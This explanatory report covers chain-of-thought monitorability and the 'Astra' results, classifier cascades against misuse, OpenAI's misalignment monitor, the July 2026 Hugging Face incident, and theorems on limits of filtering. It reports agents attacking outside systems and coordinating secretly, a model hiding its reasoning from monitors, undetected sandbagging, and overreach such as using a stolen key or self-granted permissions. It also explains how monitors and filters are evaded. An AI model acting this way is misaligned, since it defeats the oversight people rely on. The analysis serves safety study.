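A model that could control what it writes in its chain of thought could leave out anything incriminating, even if it had never been trained against a monitor. OpenAI calls this ability CoT controllability. In March 2026, it published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks to measure it. Each task combines a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

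The 13 models that OpenAI tested were bad at controlling their chains of thought, with scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI called this reassuring, because a model that can't stick to lowercase letters might also be unable to hide a plan. Telling models that they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly.

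Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning reduced it. If a model has a 95% chance of following an instruction in each sentence, independently of the others, it has about a 60% chance of writing ten sentences without a mistake, but only about an 8% chance of writing fifty. More reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control. In one small open model, the control score fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

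OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and described the test as an early warning. It also promised to publish the scores of its future models. Six months later, Astra scored far higher than its predecessors. Because length strongly affects the scores, OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI reports that Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures cover only the question-answering tasks, but OpenAI found that results on those tasks closely matched results on the full set.

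The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found a large increase. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. These figures are much higher than OpenAI's for both models, so the size of the gap depends on the test. In both tests, control declined as the reasoning got longer.

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to answer a history question while thinking about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer. The earlier models kept returning to the question. Astra presumably didn't need to write anything to recall the answer, so this example is weak evidence about whether it could hide reasoning that it did need.

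The cause is uncertain. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of OpenAI's earlier models, so one of the reasons for optimism in March no longer holds. OpenAI found that models that can do more without written reasoning also have more control. This may be because a model that doesn't depend on the text is freer to write something else, but a correlation across a few generations of models doesn't establish that.

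### Astra's reasoning in ordinary tests

CoT-Control measures whether a model can follow the kind of unusual instructions about its reasoning that users rarely give. OpenAI also ran its usual monitorability evaluations, in which nobody asks the model to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths, and so did a monitor that read everything, including actions.

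Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, left out or weakened evidence that the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap between Astra and Sol closed. That comparison understates the practical effect, because Astra writes much less than Sol at the same medium reasoning effort, and a monitor has to rely on what Astra actually writes.

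Two tests showed a gap even at longer lengths. One checked whether a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions. The influence was visible across many runs, but the reasoning in each run looked like an independent medical argument. As in the giraffe experiment, reading one conversation would not reveal the influence.

On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra sometimes described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. The UK institute found that Astra's reasoning in general was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with unclear meanings, although it was usually possible to follow.

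A monitor that read only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In a few tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In other tests, OpenAI attributes the difference to small samples or mistakes by the monitor. In one sabotage test, Astra was worse at hiding what it had done.

The decline also makes some of OpenAI's evidence about Astra's behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor raised 34 serious alarms about Astra and 73 about Sol, a reduction of 53%. But the monitor used the chain of thought to decide what counted as misaligned. If Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating text, the monitor could have missed more of its misbehaviour, which would account for some of the reduction. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because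 Astra also behaved better in tests scored on its actions. In one of these, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

### When testers tell Astra to misbehave

OpenAI separately measured what Astra could hide if it tried. Researchers told the model to do something harmful, such as sabotage a coding project, and removed the instruction from what the monitor received. The results therefore show what Astra can do, but give little evidence of how often it would do this without being told to.

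| What testers told Astra to do | Monitor that read the reasoning but not the actions | Monitor that also read the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy target | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
| Attack the decoy, knowing that a monitor was reading its reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
| Sabotage a coding project and hide it | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Missed almost nothing |
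| Do badly on a test and hide it | Caught less than 11% on multiple-choice questions and none on coding tasks | Caught almost nothing |

The decoy tests are the most relevant to ordinary use. In the second, nobody told Astra to avoid the monitor, but knowing about it was enough to make its reasoning less informative. Sol did not behave this way. Future models may well know that developers read their reasoning, because developers publish so much about doing so. But Astra was already following an order to attack in the decoy test, and mentioning the monitor had no such effect in the test of deliberately poor performance.

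Reading the actions helped a great deal in the sabotage and decoy tests, because an attack leaves evidence whatever the model writes. It helped very little when Astra deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging), because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. The monitors also differed. A specialised monitor set to be very sensitive caught nearly all the sabotage, while the general first layer of OpenAI's own monitoring system missed the sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

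Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed to write down. OpenAI gave it difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly while it was programming, each of which took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that read everything detected this every time. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier, but the result fits METR's finding that models write out their reasoning when they can't solve a task without doing so. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

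That inference may fail when a harmful project includes many steps that need written reasoning but look innocent, such as working out how a piece of software is organised. A model could write those steps down and leave the harmful purpose unwritten. The mathematics test did not cover this case, because any mathematics in the text was enough to reveal what the model was doing.

### More computation between words

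The limit offers less reassurance the more a model can do without writing. The UK institute measured this by asking models to answer competition mathematics problems immediately. It estimated the difficulty, expressed as a length of time, at which a model succeeds on half the problems. This was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

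Changing the model's architecture can increase this ability. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block, so the model repeats part of its computation before it writes the next token. This makes the computation deeper without adding parameters. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

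The 60-layer example model from the discussion of serial depth had a depth of about 5,160, or 86 per layer. If 20 of those layers ran four times each, the model would do the work of 40 + 80 = 120 layers for each token, and its depth would double to about 10,320. If the same 20 layers ran 100 times each, the depth would be about 175,000. The number of repetitions therefore matters much more than whether a model repeats layers at all.

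A looped model can still write out a chain of thought, and it needs one for problems that exceed its depth. It does only a limited amount of unwritten computation before each word, unlike designs that pass activations from one reasoning step to the next, which researchers sometimes call neuralese.

The news site The Information first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers criticized the report for causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable. Pachocki promised to share more details of the design later. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning.

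Critics worried about both the model and the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the decision "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried more about this possibility than about Astra itself.

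If Pachocki is right that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Astra is far from a model that reasons entirely in activations, and the most alarmed reactions were mistaken. But the figure compares Astra with a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. Recurrent depth also increases what a model can do without writing, and OpenAI found that this ability rises together with control over the text. Outsiders can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of greater general capability until OpenAI publishes more.

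OpenAI's explanation would be the more worrying one for other developers. They can choose not to use a particular architecture, but if monitorability falls because models are getting better at everything, including working without writing out their reasoning, then their models should also become harder to monitor, whatever their design. Pachocki describes OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring as "progressively diminishing" and hopes to supplement it with monitors that can access activations.

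The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Korbak, who works at OpenAI, as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". His colleague Micah Carroll argued that companies should agree on shared limits for monitorability, to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

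## Turning scores into decisions in deployed systems

A monitor that does well in tests can raise mostly false alarms in use, because misbehaviour is common in the tests but rare in ordinary traffic. A company therefore has to decide whether each score should trigger a second check, a refusal, a call to a member of staff, or nothing.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's model handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% are correct.

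The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = TPR · r / (TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r))

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and r is the share of exchanges that are harmful, which is 1 in 100,000. When r is this small, catching more of the harmful exchanges hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the classifier caught all 100, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise that share to 3.5%. For half the alarms to be correct, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 9 in every million harmless exchanges.

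A company can't measure r directly, because it can count only the harmful exchanges it finds. But it can estimate its false positive rate quite well, because nearly every flag on ordinary traffic is a false alarm if harmful exchanges are rare.

If the company has people check every alarm, and each check takes five minutes, the 5,090 alarms would take about 424 hours. That is a day's work for 53 people, who would find 90 harmful exchanges in total.

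If the company instead blocks every flagged answer automatically, it refuses about 56 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That may be worthwhile when the harmful request is for a nerve agent and most of the other users lose only a few minutes. But closing an account after every flag would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong. The same score can therefore justify a refusal but not a ban, so a company may need a different threshold for each.

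Several flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than one. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who has 200 harmless exchanges in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one flag, but about a 1 in 6,600 chance of three or more. These figures hold only if false alarms are unrelated, and often they aren't. A chemist whose question about a toxic reagent sets off the classifier will probably ask similar questions later, and those may set it off again.

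### What a cascade costs

A second check can remove many of the false alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose a more careful model examines the 5,090 flagged exchanges, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful exchanges and 50 harmless ones, so about 62% of the remaining alarms are correct, and two people could read all of them in a day. However, the second check misses nine harmful exchanges that the first had flagged. The 1% is probably optimistic, since a harmless exchange that one classifier wrongly flagged is more likely than most to be wrongly flagged by another.

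This arrangement is a cascade, and its average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the check that screens everything, c₂ is the cost of the more careful check, and e is the share of exchanges that go on to it.

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues that introduced the exchange classifier describes Anthropic's first cascade, in which a small language model screened traffic for a larger one. The small model cost about a third as much to run and escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the larger model costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half as much as running the larger model on everything. The small model accounts for 77% of that cost, so escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little, and saving more required a cheaper first check.

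Anthropic's production system instead uses a linear probe, which requires almost no compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The formula gives a compute requirement of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The probe's score still counts after an exchange has moved on. The system combines the two logits:

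z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, or a probability of 0.88. If the classifier's logit is −3, the combined logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. If the classifier's logit is 1, the combined logit is 1.55, or a probability of 0.82. The classifier can reverse the probe's result, but only with a strong score in the opposite direction. In Google's cascade for Gemini, by contrast, the language model's output replaces the probe's.

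A cascade can't catch a harmful exchange that its first check lets through. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the combined score catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%, and no improvement to the classifier could take it above 95%. This is a reason to set the probe's threshold low, since a false alarm from the probe only adds some computation.

Anthropic seems to have left a generous margin in the share of exchanges it escalates. On a fixed collection of attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade of this kind could let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. If the probe used almost no compute, that would mean escalating about 1% of exchanges, and the production system escalates more than five times that share. The margin is useful against attackers who adapt to the probe, a threat that the fixed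 collection could not test.

### How Anthropic's production system performed

Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored exchanges without affecting what users received. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Of the 10 million exchanges in the example, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would refuse about 5,000, or about 1 in 110 of those escalated.

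People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, a jailbreak that worked on more than five of the eight forbidden questions, and finding it took 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The computing cost is relative to the older design, which had separate classifiers for prompts and answers.

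| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The production system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. The cascade design accounts for only part of this saving, because a more efficient version of the larger classifier cut computation to a third by itself. The original system from 2025 added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model. If the older design in the table had a similar overhead, the production system would add less than 1%.

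The evidence on security is weaker because the counts are small. If the production system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, there would be about a one in two chance of it having at most one of their six vulnerabilities. The table therefore provides no evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break. Even compared with the separate classifiers, a result this good would occur by chance about one time in seven.

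Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the newer systems are probably harder to break. This calculation doesn't account for differences between the tests in their questions, their rewards and the models being protected.

The bounty programme did not find every jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. They also warn that faults in the surrounding software can defeat a classifier that works perfectly, and recommend testing the whole system.

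The improvement in refusal rate also depends on which version of the older system is the baseline. The paper's abstract and introduction compare the new system with the 2025 one, which refused an additional 0.38% of real conversations, so the new rate looks more than seven times lower. The paper's table instead uses Anthropic's later reconstruction of the older design, with newer models and thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. That version refuses only 0.073%, which makes the reduction less than a third. The table's comparison is fairer because Anthropic set both systems up in a similar way.

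By that comparison, the production system also refuses about 40% more traffic than the two-stage cascade. Anthropic chose a system that refuses more but costs much less. At these rates, the difference is 14 refusals per 100,000 queries, which most users would never notice.

### OpenAI's safeguards against misuse of Astra

OpenAI combines Astra's trained refusals with classifiers and action against individual accounts. Astra's refusals are stricter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra responded safely to OpenAI's most serious biology prompts 99.8% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Sol, but it also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology questions, twice Sol's rate. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak prompts about cybersecurity and Sol refused 59%, but this comparison favours Astra because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models.

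Anthropic and OpenAI both use cascades against misuse, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first check looks for jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's looks for a particular topic. Checking for a topic is easier because it doesn't require distinguishing students from attackers. But a topic check also escalates ordinary homework, so its value depends on how well the slower second model can make that distinction.

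For Astra, OpenAI uses both text classifiers and probes as topic checks, and a flag from any of them is enough to escalate. If two checks each miss 10% of relevant content and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% gets past both. Using both also produces more false alarms, but at this stage a false alarm only triggers a second look.

OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse and 4.7% of the harmless ones. The figures for Sol were 66.2% and 1%. Astra therefore refused about 17 more in every 100 harmful requests and about 4 more in every 100 harmless ones. Harmless requests are so much more common that they would make up most of the additional refusals in ordinary use. SecureBio counted answers that avoided the question as refusals, along with outright blocks.

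For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested the safeguards with Astra in its coding agent, Codex, and in dots, its always-on agents. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack exercises in both. They blocked 85% of high-risk cyber activity in Codex and 87.5% in dots. Without matching false alarm rates, these figures can't show how much legitimate security work the same settings would stop. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people who defend computer systems.

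OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks that work across many forbidden tasks. Four private firms found none that met its severity criteria, even with feedback on which safeguard had blocked them. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ones, and the company says it has added protections against them. One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. OpenAI does not give a rate per query as Anthropic does, so these results can't be used to rank the two companies' systems.

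Flags also accumulate on accounts. Depending on the pattern, OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, block a wider range of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, restrict some capabilities, or suspend the account. Astra also refuses more dual-use requests, those with both peaceful and harmful applications, from higher-risk accounts. Measures short of suspension suit weak evidence. For example, a chemist with three false alarms might lose some answers about toxins but keep the account.

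Many people use Astra through another company's product. If that company sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", because some of the activity it flags is valuable defensive work.

### Asking the user about a misalignment alarm

The user can review cases flagged by the misalignment monitor, since the user is usually the person who would suffer the harm and often knows whether the agent has done something unwanted. This wouldn't work for a misuse classifier, because there the user is the suspect. When the monitor for Astra pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may receive an explanation, look at what the agent did and decide whether to let it continue. The monitor keeps running if the task continues.

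This shifts much of the work of checking false alarms from OpenAI's staff to its users. In the disk-space case, where an agent was about to delete another team's folder, the engineer might recognise the folder's name or ask a colleague. This would work less well for someone who had left the agent running overnight, or had approved so many false alarms that they no longer read the alerts.

The option isn't always available. A task run through OpenAI's API can't resume after the monitor stops it. Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data, so it can't always give a detailed explanation. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

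OpenAI runs the monitor whenever Astra uses tools in its public products, except in Chat Completions, an interface where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Running it has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI describes the monitor's thresholds as conservative and warns that it can still miss misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also expects the new checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including some long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Its description of the monitor doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate for real traffic.

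OpenAI has reported more about how a similar monitor performs inside the company. The monitor assigns each problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest, P0. In one test, researchers gave Astra a real coding task and told it to also secretly sabotage copies of OpenAI's services, for example by disabling monitoring. Astra sometimes avoided a P0 rating. A lower-priority alert might still reveal the sabotage, but people might not respond quickly enough to stop it.

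### What the 54,000 Codex tasks can show

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had both models produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the employee's workspace.

The monitor rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 means behaviour that appears to be part of a wider misaligned plan.

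| | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 4 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold greatly affects how often a system interrupts work. A system that paused Astra only at level 3 would have interrupted 34 of the 54,218 tasks. If it had also paused at levels 1 and 2, it would have interrupted about 7,400, or one in seven, and few people would keep using an agent that stopped so often. Many of these pauses would have been because Astra had overstated its confidence or its success.

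Several of the level 3 cases OpenAI describes resemble the disk-space case: the user wanted something legitimate, and Astra assumed too much about what it was allowed to do. In one, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted a recurring helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave it every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

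The difference between 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol is too large to attribute to chance, but it is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the flags were correct. If the monitor wrongly gave a level 3 rating to 0.05% of tasks, about 27 of each model's flags would be false alarms. That would leave 7 real cases for Astra and 46 for Sol, a reduction of 85% instead of the reported 53%. The true reduction could also be smaller, because Astra's reasoning is less incriminating than Sol's and the monitor may miss more of its cases.

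The simulation wasn't perfectly realistic. When a judge model had to tell a task's original ending from Astra's simulated one, it picked the simulated one as the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This difference doesn't seem to explain the result, although a model might behave better than usual when it suspects a test. Among tasks in which neither model voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

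*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary posted on the discussion site LessWrong, objects to treating results like these as evidence that a model is better aligned in general. It argues that OpenAI should say "better on the evals" if that is what it means. This is a reasonable criticism of the headline claim, but the simulation is close to the right test for predicting how often the monitor would interrupt OpenAI's own programmers. OpenAI recommends the simulation mainly for that purpose, because outside customers give Astra different work.

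### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks on practice targets.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Any monitoring OpenAI had in place did not lead it to the cause in time to stop the attack.

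OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that retrospective tests suggest the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had adequate controls but was not using them where it needed them. Astra was not involved in the incident.

The claim is plausible but weaker than it may appear, because OpenAI ran the tests itself after it knew what the attack looked like. Its public safeguards also block much of the exploit development that ExploitGym requires, so they might have prevented the attack by stopping the agents from doing the test at all. That would show little about whether the safeguards could tell an attack on a practice target from an attack on Hugging Face.

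OpenAI's post doesn't list which safeguards the evaluation lacked, but the changes that followed suggest the likeliest gaps were incomplete monitoring of evaluations and weak isolation. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Codex and many of its large training runs for misalignment. It has since extended monitoring to everything Astra does with tools inside the company, including evaluations and all training runs, and strengthened the barriers between research systems and the internet. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it made changes, and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August.

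METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the monitors described so far could miss this coordination because they read one conversation at a time. An agent that reads a message and passes on a file may look harmless by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many agents.

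METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. A monitor that checked only for stolen answers might have missed the early stages. A broader check, such as whether an agent was acting on systems outside its task, would have covered both aims.

To measure how dangerous a model is, an evaluation like ExploitGym has to let it attempt dangerous things, so the misuse filters that normally block such work have to be off or unable to intervene. A misalignment monitor can stay on, because it can allow attacks on the practice target and stop attacks on anything else. Misuse filters can also run in an observation-only mode, recording what they would have blocked. OpenAI used that mode in a later test, based on the incident, that offered models a decoy system to attack.

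Astra never attacked the decoy, whereas Sol did so in more than half of its runs. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that this doesn't hold everywhere, so better alignment may not have solved as much of the problem as the decoy result alone would suggest. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tests in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In later results from the institute, the rate of completed attacks was 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

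Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it, so it may behave differently when the targets are real. The institute is still studying this, but notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. Developers therefore can't safely assume that a model will attack only when the target is fake, and an evaluation like this one needs both isolation and a monitor that can stop it.

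## What filtering cannot detect, in theory and by its nature

Some of the failures described so far are fixable. A company can switch on a monitor it had left off, or retrain a classifier that mislabels chemistry homework as weapons research. Other failures would remain even with excellent engineering. A filter may lack the computing power to work out what a text contains. It may also lack the fact that makes an answer harmful, such as who is asking, and extra computing power can't supply that fact if the text doesn't include it.

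### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can pick out the harmful prompts. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a predictably long series of steps to solve. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up the solution.

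The proof uses a puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. To solve it, start with a number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Suppose r is 3, n is 77 and t is 10. Squaring 3 gives 9, and squaring 9 gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. Continuing this way, the tenth squaring also gives 4. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so they only need to compute 3^4, which takes two squarings instead of ten. In a real puzzle, n is so large that nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time, so only the person who chose them can use this shortcut. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, but researchers haven't found one in decades.

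The theorem covers filters that receive each prompt and either block it or pass it on. Developers may query the model while they build the filter, but the filter can't use the model's parameters or activations. The filter must also pass nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent requests, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

For any such source, Ball and colleagues show that there is a model, and a way to generate harmful prompts for it, with three properties. The model responds to these prompts much as an unguarded model would respond to an open request for the same harm. It treats almost all innocent prompts normally, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. And any sufficiently fast filter flags the harmful prompts hardly more often than the innocent ones:

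true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + δ

δ is a small number that shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get longer. If a company accepts false alarms on 0.1% of innocent prompts, its filter can catch little more than 0.1% of these harmful ones, about what it would catch by flagging prompts at random.

The result depends on the model having more computing power than the filter. Anyone could recover the harmful request from the prompt in about t steps. The model has time for that many, but the filter has time for fewer than t^ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If t were a trillion and ε were 0.5, the theorem would cover filters that take up to about a million steps. More training examples wouldn't help such a filter, because it still wouldn't have time to recover the request.

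The theorem doesn't give a value of ε for real systems. The version published at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), notes that Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The theorem requires such a gap, but it doesn't show whether a filter with, say, a tenth of a model's computing power is too weak.

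A filter could also rewrite every prompt to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues also prove that if some hidden mark in a text can survive a given class of edits, then for some models there are harmful prompts that survive those edits too.

### When the harm is in the answer

Filtering a model's answers is often easier than filtering its prompts. If a model recovered a hidden request for a nerve agent, it would normally still write the instructions in readable text, which a filter could check. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their second theorem concerns answers whose harm is hard to establish.

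The 2026 paper shows that for every model M, there is another model, M′, that runs about as fast, and a measure of harm by which M′ gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's. An efficient filter may run for longer than the model, but its running time can't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It lacks the computing power to match the outside world, where the harm may appear only after a much longer process. The paper concludes that we can ultimately judge how harmful an answer is only by carrying it out in the world.

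That conclusion is too broad. The proof constructs the measure of harm together with the model, so that the harm will be hard to detect. It doesn't show that filters must miss something people already want to prevent, such as instructions for chemical weapons. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded. A filter could easily miss that, but nobody has shown that detecting it takes more computation than a filter could have. Someone who compared several such plans might notice which clients they left out.

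### What follows for deployed models

In *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), Gluch says the group began by asking whether people could align language models from outside, without understanding how they work inside, and that the answer was a resounding no. The article concludes that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. But the theorem shows only that some models can't be filtered, not that Claude or GPT-6 Astra has prompts that no fast filter can recognise. According to the 2025 paper, the model in its proof may behave in a contrived way.

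The result matters most to a regulator who wants one filter guaranteed to work on every model without anyone inspecting the model. If the cryptographic assumption is true, no such filter can exist, so Ball and colleagues have good reason to recommend that auditors have access to models' parameters. A company guarding its own model is in a better position because it can study what that model does. But designing a small filter well still doesn't guarantee that it will work, so the company has to rely on measured error rates.

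Ball and colleagues defend their contrived model by pointing out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed artificial. In 2016, someone used such a weakness to steal more than $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The warning is reasonable, especially since a general-purpose model can already carry out many instructions that a small filter can't work through. In the paper's experiments, two public filters missed many known jailbreaks, but this is weaker support because poor training could explain much of it without the theorem.

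Ball and colleagues also conclude that resources for safety must at least match those for capability. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it limits what one kind of filter can guarantee in the worst case, not how well a company's controls work overall. Red teamers found Anthropic's production system hard to break, although it uses very little computation. This result doesn't refute the theorem, since red teamers try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

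The theorem covers only filters that read prompts or answers, so it does not apply to chain-of-thought monitors, which could be useful here. An ordinary transformer can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down, so it would have to work through a long puzzle in its chain of thought or hand it to another program. Either would leave evidence for a monitor, as Astra's secret mathematics did in OpenAI's test. Models that compute more between words would leave less evidence.

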